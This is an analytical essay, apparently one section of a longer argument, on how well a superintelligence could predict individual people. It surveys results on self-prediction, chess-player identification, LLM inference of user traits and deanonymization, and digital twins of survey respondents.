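Few people would let a coin toss decide whether they quit their job, but the economist Steven Levitt set up a website that tossed coins for people who were stuck on decisions like this. People whose toss came out in favour of a change were more likely to make it, but not all of them did. Even if a predictor couldn't predict the toss, it would have an advantage if it knew who was likely to ignore the result.

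### Predicting oneself

*The Ammann Hypothesis* applies the gap between generating and predicting to a brain that predicts itself. A brain that forecasts what will happen around it must also forecast its own actions, since they affect what happens. If the part that predicts has no access to the hidden state of the part that chooses, it will be uncertain about what the brain will do, like the listener in the two-coin game. The post suggests that this uncertainty would feel like a mysterious force choosing one's actions, and that people may call it free will.

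The hypothesis requires parts of the brain to be partly hidden from one another, which is plausible. But the post gives no evidence that the uncertainty comes from this rather than from ordinary noise. Uncertainty about oneself also doesn't match the feeling of freedom very well. Most people are very confident that they won't jump in front of the next train, and still feel that not jumping is their free choice. Someone with hiccups can't predict exactly when the next one will come, and doesn't feel that they chose it.

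Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't limit what an outside observer can predict, because the observer may have information or computing power that the brain can't use on itself. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before they were aware of deciding. The predictions were right about 60% of the time. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska later reached similar accuracy in the same kind of task using only earlier button presses. An observer can therefore use a few past choices to predict the next one somewhat better than chance, before the person feels they have made it.

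### Forecasts that people can defy

Someone who hears a forecast of their behaviour can set out to prove it wrong. Suppose a customer orders coffee whenever a forecaster announces tea, and tea whenever the forecaster announces coffee. Neither announcement can be right, even if the customer's reaction is completely determined and the forecaster knows exactly what it will be. Legg's defeating sequence works in the same way.

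The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in the 1960s that a person could defy a forecast of their behaviour even if it were kept secret from them. If they had the same data, theories and computing ability as the forecaster, they could work out the forecast for themselves and then act differently.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work out everything the person will do, including the person's own calculation. The person has to reproduce the forecaster's entire calculation, including the part that predicts the person's calculation. However much time one of them has, the other could have enough to finish, but they can't both have enough.

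A person therefore can't count on defying a secret forecast from a much faster system, though they might defy one from a very simple system. A player who knew the rule behind Shannon's machine could win three rounds in four by breaking each pattern as soon as the machine began using it to predict. To do this, they would have to keep track of all 16 bits of the machine's memory in their head.

The physicist David Wolpert has proved more general limits on prediction. For example, suppose a computer P has to say whether another computer, Q, will answer yes, and Q has to say whether P will answer no. If P answers yes, it is right only if Q also answers yes, but then Q has wrongly said that P will answer no. If P answers no, it is right only if Q also answers no, but then Q has wrongly said that P won't answer no. So at least one of them must be wrong, however powerful they are.

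Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* explains that no physical computer, even an infinitely fast one, can correctly predict the future of every system outside itself. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that such limits hold even in a universe with finitely many possible states and don't rely on chaos or quantum mechanics. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) also shows that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device", his counterpart to a universal computer.

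These theorems show that every predictor must fail at something, but not that it must fail at predicting people or anything else worth predicting. The example with P and Q also depends on each computer having to predict the other. If Q didn't have to predict P, the argument wouldn't rule out P predicting Q correctly every time. A person can't predict a superintelligence in detail, so the example doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail to predict a person.

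Some forecasts can come true even after publication. The social scientist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 how a pollster could allow for voters' reactions. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote after a poll that showed an even race, but loses half a percentage point for every point above 50% that the pollster forecasts, because some voters like to back the underdog. If the pollster publishes a forecast of p, the candidate's actual share will be

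f(p) = 60% − ½(p − 50%).

A forecast of 60% would produce a result of 55%. But solving f(p) = p gives 56.7%, and a pollster who publishes that figure will be right. Simon proved that at least one such forecast always exists if the voters' reaction has no sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

This works less well for a single defiant person. Suppose the chance that they order tea falls steadily from 100% to zero as the announced probability of tea rises from zero to 100%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, which is no more useful than a guess. If they always order coffee when the announced probability of tea is 50% or more, and tea when it is lower, no forecast is accurate.

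However, a system trying to influence someone has little reason to announce its forecasts. For example, a shopkeeper who expects customers to want umbrellas can put the umbrellas by the door without telling anyone why.

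## What a small amount of data reveals about a person

Premise 3 is that a superintelligence would see only a limited sample of any one person's behaviour. How strongly this supports the argument depends on how much information the sample contains, and even a small sample can contain much more than people notice.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose an observer hears the last flip of the sticky coin, which repeats 90% of the time, over a bad phone line that swaps heads and tails one time in ten. If they hear "heads", the next flip will be heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. What they heard provides 0.32 bits of information about the next flip, compared with 0.53 bits from the last flip itself. They can't recover the missing 0.21 bits by analysing the call more cleverly.

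The data-processing inequality is the general rule. Let F be something a person will do, D all the data a predictor has, and G any forecast it calculates from D. Then

I(F;G) ≤ I(F;D).

The proof adds up the information that D and G together carry about F in two different orders:

I(F;D) + I(F;G|D) = I(F;G) + I(F;D|G).

I(F;G|D) is the information about F that G would add for someone who already knows D. It is zero, because that person could calculate G themselves. I(F;D|G) can't be negative, so I(F;G) can't be larger than I(F;D). Random numbers don't help the predictor either, unless they are related to the person.

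The inequality holds for any level of intelligence, but we can't use it to work out how large I(F;D) is. D includes both this person's own record and everything the predictor knows about other people. D can also grow if the predictor can ask questions, because the answers are new data.

### Why a small sample can go a long way

A 300-word message contains about 1,500 bits of information, at Shannon's rough figure of 1 bit per letter. Most of those bits concern the message's topic, but spelling, word choice and what the writer leaves unexplained also depend on things like age, education and home country. Human readers pay little attention to most of these clues.

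Weak clues can add up quickly. Suppose 2% of people are teachers, and each of ten unrelated writing habits is 1.5 times as common among teachers as among everyone else. Seeing one of these habits in someone's writing raises the probability that they are a teacher to only about 3%, but seeing all ten raises it to 54%.

Knowing how other people behave makes each clue about a new person more useful. Suppose half of all customers order tea 90% of the time, and the other half order coffee 90% of the time. After seeing a stranger order tea once, a predictor with this information would put the chance of tea next time at 82%. A predictor that starts by treating every possible preference as equally likely would estimate 67%, and would need to see four teas in a row to reach 83%.

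In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in chess. They took a model that predicts people's moves from the position and the player's rating, trained it further on players with long records, and matched each new player to the most similar of these. With 20 games from each of 110 new players, the model correctly predicted 53.2% of their moves, up from 51.5%. Without the other players' records, the same games raised this only to 51.9%. An earlier method needed about 5,000 games per player for a comparable gain.

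### Yudkowsky's alien message

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* is a well-known argument that an extreme amount can be inferred from little data. In the story, people on an Earth with an average IQ of 140 see stars flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The flickers form a picture of about 4.2 million bits, roughly as much data as the plain text of a novel. Another picture arrives every ten years.

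Scientists guess that the first picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The second picture shows how the objects move, and the third how their motion changes. By the fifth, the scientists can predict the pictures almost exactly. The senders turn out to be rather stupid beings whose computer is running our universe. Humans eventually work out the senders' psychology, talk them into providing internet access, and build nanomachines in their world.

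Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks people who cite this limit wrongly assume that humans come close to it.

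The story illustrates this claim but isn't evidence for it, because Yudkowsky chose what the alien universe was like. A few pictures are enough in the story because the same short equations govern everything in them. A person's choices also depend on many details that can't be derived from a short law, such as their memories, their friends and an argument they had this morning. Each independent detail takes more data to determine, and some change from day to day. So the assumption that the data come from a simple, lawful source mostly fails for an individual.

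In one way, though, a person is easier to model than the aliens. The scientists in the story had to start from nothing, while a system trained on human writing has already learned a great deal about what people have in common. It only has to learn how a particular person differs from similar people.

The story also assumes an enormous amount of thinking. Its scientists have ten years for each picture, and Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner, which uses a method called Solomonoff induction, would need infinite computing power to consider every hypothesis that a computer could run. But small programs do well against people at matching pennies, which suggests that people aren't much like ciphers. A shortage of relevant data is therefore probably a more serious obstacle to predicting them than a shortage of computing power.

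### Singling out one person in eight billion

A small amount of data can be enough to identify someone. Each yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, which halves the number of candidates. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, more than the world's population, 33 well-chosen questions could single out anyone alive. A birthday, without the year, provides about 8.5 of those 33 bits.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two classic results. A postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population, and four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. But knowing someone's birthday and postcode helps very little in predicting whether they will accept a job offer.

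### Chess players

Chess is useful for comparing the two tasks because websites record every move of millions of games. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 400 players, many of whom had played more than 20,000 games. To identify who played a set of 100 games, they ran all 400 models and picked the one that predicted the most moves correctly. This method identified the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% by chance. When they used only the players' serious mistakes, it was right 99% of the time.

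The models did much less well at predicting the next move. For players with at least 40,000 games, a personal model got 58.0% of moves right, while a general model for players of similar strength got 52.8%. Personal models trained on only 1,000 games did worse than the general one.

Chess players can be identified partly because they often repeat the same openings. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed the openings and still identified 86% of players among 2,844 candidates, using 100 games from each. A simple comparison of moves identified 24%. Among 41,184 players, their method found the right one 54% of the time. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) reached 94.4% accuracy among 47,864 players, where a random guess would be right 0.002% of the time. For 10,000 players who were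 not in the training data, accuracy was 87.6%.

| Work | Games used to identify a player | Candidates | Players identified | Next move, general model | Next move, personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues, separate models | 100 | 400 | 98% | 52.8% | 58.0% |
| Tang and colleagues | 20 | 1,100 | 89% | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| Omi and colleagues | 100 | 47,864 | 94.4% | 54.4% | 59.0% |

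The 89% is for players whose other games were in the training data.

The same small advantage explains both columns of results. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so on average a move reveals as much about the player as knowing the player reveals about the move. When the scores that Tang and colleagues report are converted into bits, their general model has an average log-score penalty of 2.18 bits per move. The penalty falls to 2.10 bits with 20 games by the player and to 2.07 with about 2,500. Knowing the player therefore provides roughly 0.1 bits of information about each move.

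It takes about 10 bits of information to identify one player among 1,100. Each move provides about 0.1 bits, and this adds up over moves by the same player, so around a hundred moves, or two or three games, could be enough in principle. But knowing who is playing improves a forecast of the next move by only about 0.1 bits, however many moves the predictor has already seen.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues give a formula for the number of moves that is sure to be enough. Suppose the right model predicts a fraction p(1 + ε) of moves correctly and every wrong model a fraction p, where p is at least one half. Then

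m = (24/ε²) [ln n + ln(1/δ)]

moves will pick out the right player from n candidates with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With accuracies of 55% and 50%, 400 players and a 90% chance of success, this gives about 20,000 moves. That is a cautious figure, since 100 games contain only about 4,000 moves by one player. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, going from 400 candidates to eight billion would merely triple it. In practice, some of the eight billion would probably play too much alike for this to work.

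Larger models have improved next-move prediction only slightly. The model in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) correctly predicted 57.1% of moves on a different set of games, given the players' ratings but not their identities. A version one sixteenth the size reached 55.4%. *Otter* (2026) reports a new record with a smaller model that also uses the time left on the clock, which suggests that some of the remaining errors come from information the models weren't given. Some are probably due to noise, because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

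A personal model can still capture broader patterns. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite players using only their games against opponents outside the group, then simulated games between the eight and compared them with 1,609 real ones. One method brought the mix of wins, draws and losses closer to that of the real games, and another brought the openings closer. With the second method, matching each model to the right player reproduced the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 ways of assigning the models. So the models partly predicted what would usually happen between two players, without using any of their games against each other.

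### What language models infer about a writer

A small amount of text may reveal some of a person's traits. In 2024, *Language Models Model Us* tested GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, on dating-site profiles. Most of the experiments used 300 profiles, averaging 300 words each. The baseline was the score someone could get by knowing only how common each answer was.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
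| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| College education | 79% | 56% |
| Age, up to 30 or over | 66% | 53% |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% |

The model did worse on sexual orientation than someone who always answered "straight", but its probabilities still contained useful information. After the researchers corrected them for systematic errors, its error score fell from 0.42 to 0.18, below the baseline of 0.29. Dating profiles are an easy case because people write them to describe themselves. On student essays about set topics, accuracy for gender was about 80%.

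More recent work looks for these inferences inside the model. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from a small part of a language model's internal state, without using the text. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. However, synthetic authors may fit stereotypes better than real people do.

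In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a 2025 study from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues trained a decoder to read what a model has inferred about its user from the model's internal activity. The decoder did better than asking the model directly. They warn that such inferences can distort a model's behaviour, for example if it infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces their fears.

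*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 user attributes in three models, using about 58,000 conversations and prompts. The researchers could read and change a model's beliefs about the user. In one example, the model recommended cheaper travel after they lowered the income it had inferred. Their method measures what the model believes about the user, which may be wrong.

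In the same study, detectors trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on ordinary conversation. High accuracy on artificial data is therefore a poor guide to what a model can pick up from a real user.

### Recognising and unmasking authors

A language model can sometimes identify a writer from their style and interests. *Language Models Model Us* reports that a version of GPT-4 named Gwern as the author of a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. This is a single case, and Gwern has published so much that the model had probably seen a lot of his writing in training.

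Lermen and colleagues tested people who are less well known. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They then gave a language model with web search a summary of each user's posts. The model correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The same approach identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, with two wrong answers, although the researchers had to judge these matches by hand.

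In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right. It found 45.1% of the matches, while an older method that compared lists of attributes such as employers and cities found 0.1%. The researchers also split each of 5,000 Reddit users' comments into earlier and later sets, at least a year apart. With the same 99% requirement, the system matched about a third of the users among 10,000 candidates.

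How well a system can match someone's accounts depends heavily on how much they share. Another test matched 9,781 people's posts in a general film forum to their posts in more specialised ones. When 90% of the matches it proposed were correct, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Letting the model reason for longer about the same posts raised the share of all users found from 5.2% to 8.5%. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the quicker analysis had not used all the information in the posts.

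Unmasking may work less often in practice than in these tests. People who link their accounts to their real names may care less about anonymity and reveal more, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Even so, unmasking weakens premise 3. A few anonymous posts may reveal little about what someone will do, but they may be enough for a predictor to find the person's name, and with it years of other posts and records.

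### How much more text would help

A few hundred words of a person's writing often reveal their gender, education and ethnicity. GPT-3.5 found age and sexual orientation harder to infer, and personality tends to be less apparent and to depend more on the topic. *Language Models Model Us* argues that beliefs, personality and willingness to trust matter more for manipulation than demographic traits do, but it didn't test them.

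Longer conversations can reveal more. The same post describes a study in which 19 people chatted with a language model while detectors estimated their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Average accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% as the chats went on. The participants could see the estimates, which may have changed how they wrote.

The chess results suggest that the benefit of more data diminishes quickly. Identification improved little beyond about 50 games, and the first 20 games gave about two thirds of the improvement in next-move prediction that 2,500 games did. Writing may be different, because a person can reveal an important new fact at any time, such as an illness or a plan to move abroad. *Language Models Model Us* suggests measuring how well a model understands someone by how well it predicts their next words, and tracking how this changes as it reads more, but leaves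 that experiment to future work.

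## Tests of models built to predict particular people

Since 2024, researchers have directly tested how well a language model can predict one person's answers. They give the model hours of material about someone, ask it new questions, and compare its answers with the person's own. They call such a model a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

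### How researchers build and score a twin

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, in four sessions totalling about two and a half hours. The researchers turned each person's answers into a text, put it in the prompt of GPT-4.1-mini, and asked the model to respond as that person to 88 questions that the text left out. These came from 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement and a study in which people decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a given price.

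For a yes-or-no question, the twin's answer is either right or wrong. For a numerical one, accuracy is 1 minus the error as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%. When the participants answered the same 88 questions again in the last session, their new answers matched their old ones with an accuracy of 81.7%. The twins were therefore about 88% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers.

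*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. A language model then read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. In the first version of the study, the model predicted participants' answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later.

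A late-2026 revision replaces GPT-4o with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves out survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. The interview simulations now match 69.4% of people's answers exactly. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raises this to 72.8%, compared with 79.5% for the retest. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth owns part of it. They collected the data before the company existed but made the revisions afterwards.

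### Why the same twin can look good or bad

A predictor that knows nothing about the person can also score well relative to test-retest consistency, so a ratio of 88% or 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Random answers to Toubia and colleagues' questions are 59.2% accurate, which is 72% of the retest figure. In Park and colleagues' study, giving everyone the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, or 75% of the retest figure. The table also shows how much of the gap between its baseline and the retest figure each set of simulations closes.

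| | Survey twins | Interviews only | Interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with no personal data | 59.2% (random) | 59.3% (most common answer) | 59.3% (most common answer) |
| Simulation | 71.7% | 69.4% | 72.8% |
| Person's own retest | 81.7% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Simulation as a share of retest | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of the gap from baseline to retest | 56% | 50% | 67% |

Researchers also report correlations, where 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that they love their family and disagrees that they would steal from a shop. A twin that gives these typical answers for everyone will correlate highly with each person across questions, even though it doesn't distinguish between people. The correlation across people, calculated separately for each question, shows whether the twin gives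 higher answers for the people who really gave higher ones, and the twin with the typical answers would score zero on it.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the correlation across people is more often useful, since social scientists usually want to know who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product. They note that Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions. This may explain why, in the revised study, simulations given only people's demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with those people's scores on five personality traits, even though the simulations' average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the sample average for everyone.

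Two sets of predictions can be equally accurate but differ in how well they correlate with actual answers across people. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate how strongly they feel a lack of control, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from full histories might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of twins are off by one point on every answer, but only those built from full histories put the two people in the right order.

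### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test so far. They registered their plans in advance and invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. Participants said, for example, whether they would share a particular news article, apply for a particular job, or accept an algorithm making hiring decisions. Many of the questions were new, so their results could not have been in the models' training data.

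The researchers compared twins given a person's full history with simulations given only 14 demographic facts or no personal data. The last column is a conversion explained below.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Approximate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 | 0.03 bits |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 | 0.015 bits |
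| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 | 0.005 bits |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 | 0 bits |

Nearly nine tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers came from what the model knew about people in general. The difference in accuracy between full histories and demographics alone was small enough to be due to chance. The histories clearly improved the correlation, but only to 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

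The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line forecast accounts for, which here is 4%. If the twins' answers and the real ones follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with the familiar bell curve for each, the mutual information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²) = −½ log₂(0.96) ≈ 0.03 bits.

That is about a third of what you learn about a chess player's next move from knowing who they are. If one person's twin gave a higher answer than another's, the two people's own answers would be in the same order about 56% of the time. Even the best use of a twin's answer would reduce the typical error by only 2%, so it isn't surprising that accuracy barely changed.

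These figures are for an average question, and some questions were much easier to predict. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. For people's sense of lacking control, it was 0.56, equivalent to about 0.27 bits. The correlation was also above average for questions about personality and reasoning, and below average for questions about politics and those with a socially desirable answer.

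Peng and colleagues got their main results from GPT-4.1. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. None had a higher correlation than the original GPT-4.1, which reached 0.23 when set to avoid random variation in its answers. Replacing the full history with a summary a tenth as long made little difference.

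The twins' answers were too close to the answers the model gave with no personal data. On average, they differed from those answers by only 17.5% of the scale, but from the real people's answers by 25%. They also varied less than people's answers did for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Park and colleagues checked for the same problem in their revised study. Given only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with its own default answer 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Given interviews and surveys, it agreed with its default 64% of the time and with the person 73%. So this fault isn't inherent in twins, at least on questions about attitudes that the interviews and surveys cover well.

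### Right about the average and wrong about the person

A correlation of 0.20 may even overstate how well the twins modeled individuals. In some of the mega-study's experiments, different people saw different versions of a question. A model can predict some of the differences between their answers from the usual effect of each version, without any other information about them. This is why simulations with no personal data still had a correlation of 0.08.

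In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) removed this effect from 12 comparisons in the original Twin-2K-500 experiments by subtracting the average answer for each version before calculating the correlation. The median correlation was 0.028, and only two correlations exceeded 0.10.

One of the experiments tests framing, the tendency to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses instead of gains. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, which is fairly close. But within each version, the correlation between a twin's answer and the person's was 0.003, so the twins did not predict who would be unusually cautious or bold. Another experiment had the highest correlation of any in the study, 0.26, but the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

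Wang and colleagues tested whether twins could replace some of the people in a study without making its results less precise, a property they call statistical substitutability. They simulated studies with only 90% of the people needed. In 500 attempts for each comparison at the original sample sizes, the twins' answers never contained enough information to make up for the missing 10%.

Later tests used newer models and a more favourable subject, what Democrats and Republicans think of each other. GPT-5.4 had an average correlation of 0.22 within each party, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen3.8 did slightly worse than Qwen3.5, although its average answers were closer to people's.

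*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found similar results with other models. It gave the Twin-2K-500 tasks to six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so no model clearly improved on GPT-4.1-mini. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions were much higher.

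Many of the errors came from models giving answers that were too well informed or too rational. In one test, people saw a high or low number, which tends to pull guesses towards it, and then estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. For three of the models, between 93% and almost 100% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In another, people were asked whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to avoid a flu with a 10% chance of doing so. About 45% of people refused, compared with fewer than 10% of the twins in each of the five models with reported figures. A model may be able to state that people make such mistakes and still not make them when it answers as a particular person.

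A test based on social media posts gave even weaker results. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked four models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, after reading typically about 870 words of that user's posts. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. Two smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts.

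Most of these users scored high on openness, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will have a low average error. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Giving the models more text didn't reliably help. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models are small, so the study is weak evidence of what current systems could infer from the same posts.

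### Predicting choices with Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, takes a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, then predicts that participant's next choice. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments.

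*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines one of these experiments, the two-step task. Participants make two choices in a row to win a reward, and their choices show how far they plan ahead instead of repeating whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur's average log-score penalty is 0.51 in natural-log units, or about 0.74 bits. Random guessing between two options would give a penalty of 1 bit, so Centaur removes roughly a quarter of the uncertainty about each choice. It does this using the rules of the task, general patterns in how people play, and the participant's earlier choices, but the score doesn't show how much each contributes.

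Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the task by itself. Its simulated players included planners, non-planners and some in between, in proportions similar to those of the real participants. Centaur therefore generated a realistic mix of players, but a model can do this without being able to tell which kind of player a particular person is.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a theory of the mind. They call it a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". They note that the first version of the Centaur study described it as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version made a more modest claim.

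This objection matters more to psychologists than to a would-be manipulator, who would be satisfied with good forecasts even if the model works nothing like a brain. But the forecasts would also have to be accurate in unfamiliar situations. Centaur did worse than GPT when Peng and colleagues used it to build twins for the mega-study. They suggest that the cause may be Centaur's older Llama base model, the format of the prompts, or the unfamiliar questions.

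### Are people too inconsistent to predict?

Studies of digital twins treat people's test-retest consistency as a practical ceiling on accuracy, but a model could in principle exceed it. Suppose someone says yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on their mood. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. If every question in Park and colleagues' survey had two options, the retest agreement of 79.5% would allow an accuracy of up to 88%.

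The same is true of correlations. If a person's two answers differ only because of independent noise, a perfect estimate of their usual answer will correlate with any single answer at the square root of the retest correlation. Park and colleagues report a retest correlation of 0.76 for questions with ordered answers, which would allow a perfect twin to reach 0.87. Their simulations with interviews and surveys reached 0.64, after a correction for the small number of answer options. However, people who remember their answers from two weeks earlier will seem more consistent than they are, which makes the ceiling look too high.

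Inconsistency therefore explains some of the errors, but it leaves a clear gap that better predictors could close. This gap is harder to estimate for the mega-study because its main results don't include a retest of the new questions. Some of the variation that the twins failed to predict must be noise, but nobody knows how much.

### Is the problem the data or the models?

Peng and colleagues tried to tell these two explanations apart using XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. For each of 106 outcomes, they trained it on the histories of up to 650 people and those people's answers to the question, then had it predict other people's answers. This gave XGBoost an advantage over the twins, which never saw anyone's answer to the question, but its average correlation still stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people.

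The researchers conclude that the histories have limited potential to predict these outcomes, even though the histories draw on decades of research into personality and decision-making. This conclusion is stronger than the result supports. By the data-processing inequality, a predictor's performance gives only a lower bound on the information in the histories, so a better predictor might find more. A sample of 650 people is also small for learning how hundreds of past answers relate to a new one.

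Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *SYN-DIGITS* that twins can leave a lot of information unused. They had GPT-4.1-mini predict how 500 real users of a film website had rated 250 films, using each user's ratings of 250 other films. The average correlation across people was 0.35. It rose to 0.41 when the model predicted one film at a time, with the user's ratings of the remaining 249 added to the prompt.

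They then fitted a linear formula that predicted the twins' ratings of the missing film from the twins' ratings of the others, and applied it to the real users' ratings. For example, if twins that rate one heist film highly also tend to rate another highly, the formula will predict that a real user who liked the first will like the second. This raised the correlation to 0.52, an increase from 0.13 to 0.22 bits in the Gaussian conversion, with no new data about the users. Although the twins were poor at predicting individuals' ratings, their ratings were a good guide to which tastes go together.

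The method also worked on the Twin-2K-500 data. Toubia and colleagues had trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants' answers. The model's own answers had an average correlation of only 0.06 with people's, but the formula based on them reached 0.30, the best result among the 13 kinds of twin that Fan and colleagues tested.

Rearranging a person's survey history can also improve predictions slightly. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model sort each history into the person's background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. In a test with 100 people, this raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano and 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

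Further training has helped most when it included the questions the model later had to answer. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy on new people rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, compared with 72.8% for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 without such training. Training on demographics instead of interviews and surveys gave 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on detailed information about each person.

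But more information of the same kind soon adds little. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Demographics alone gave 60.4%, so a fifth of the interview provided about three quarters of the full interview's gain over demographics. The content of the information seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality questionnaire almost as well from the most relevant parts of a person's history as from all of it.

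Both the data and the models limit today's twins. The models' faults look easier to fix, since a linear formula that runs on any laptop improved the film forecasts more than newer models have improved most twins. This gives little support to the idea that individuals are hard to predict because prediction needs enormous computing power. However, none of these studies used the most capable models of late 2026, and most of the twins drew on only two or three hours of a person's answers. Years of private messages might add much more useful information, or might mostly repeat what those answers already reveal.

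### What people do with real money

Most of these tests compare a twin's answers with the person's. Park and colleagues also had their participants play five economic games for real money, with choices such as how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on demographics had an average error of 0.27. Adding interviews and surveys gave an error of 0.29, no better than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants played the games again, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21, so they were consistent enough that a better predictor could have had a lower error.

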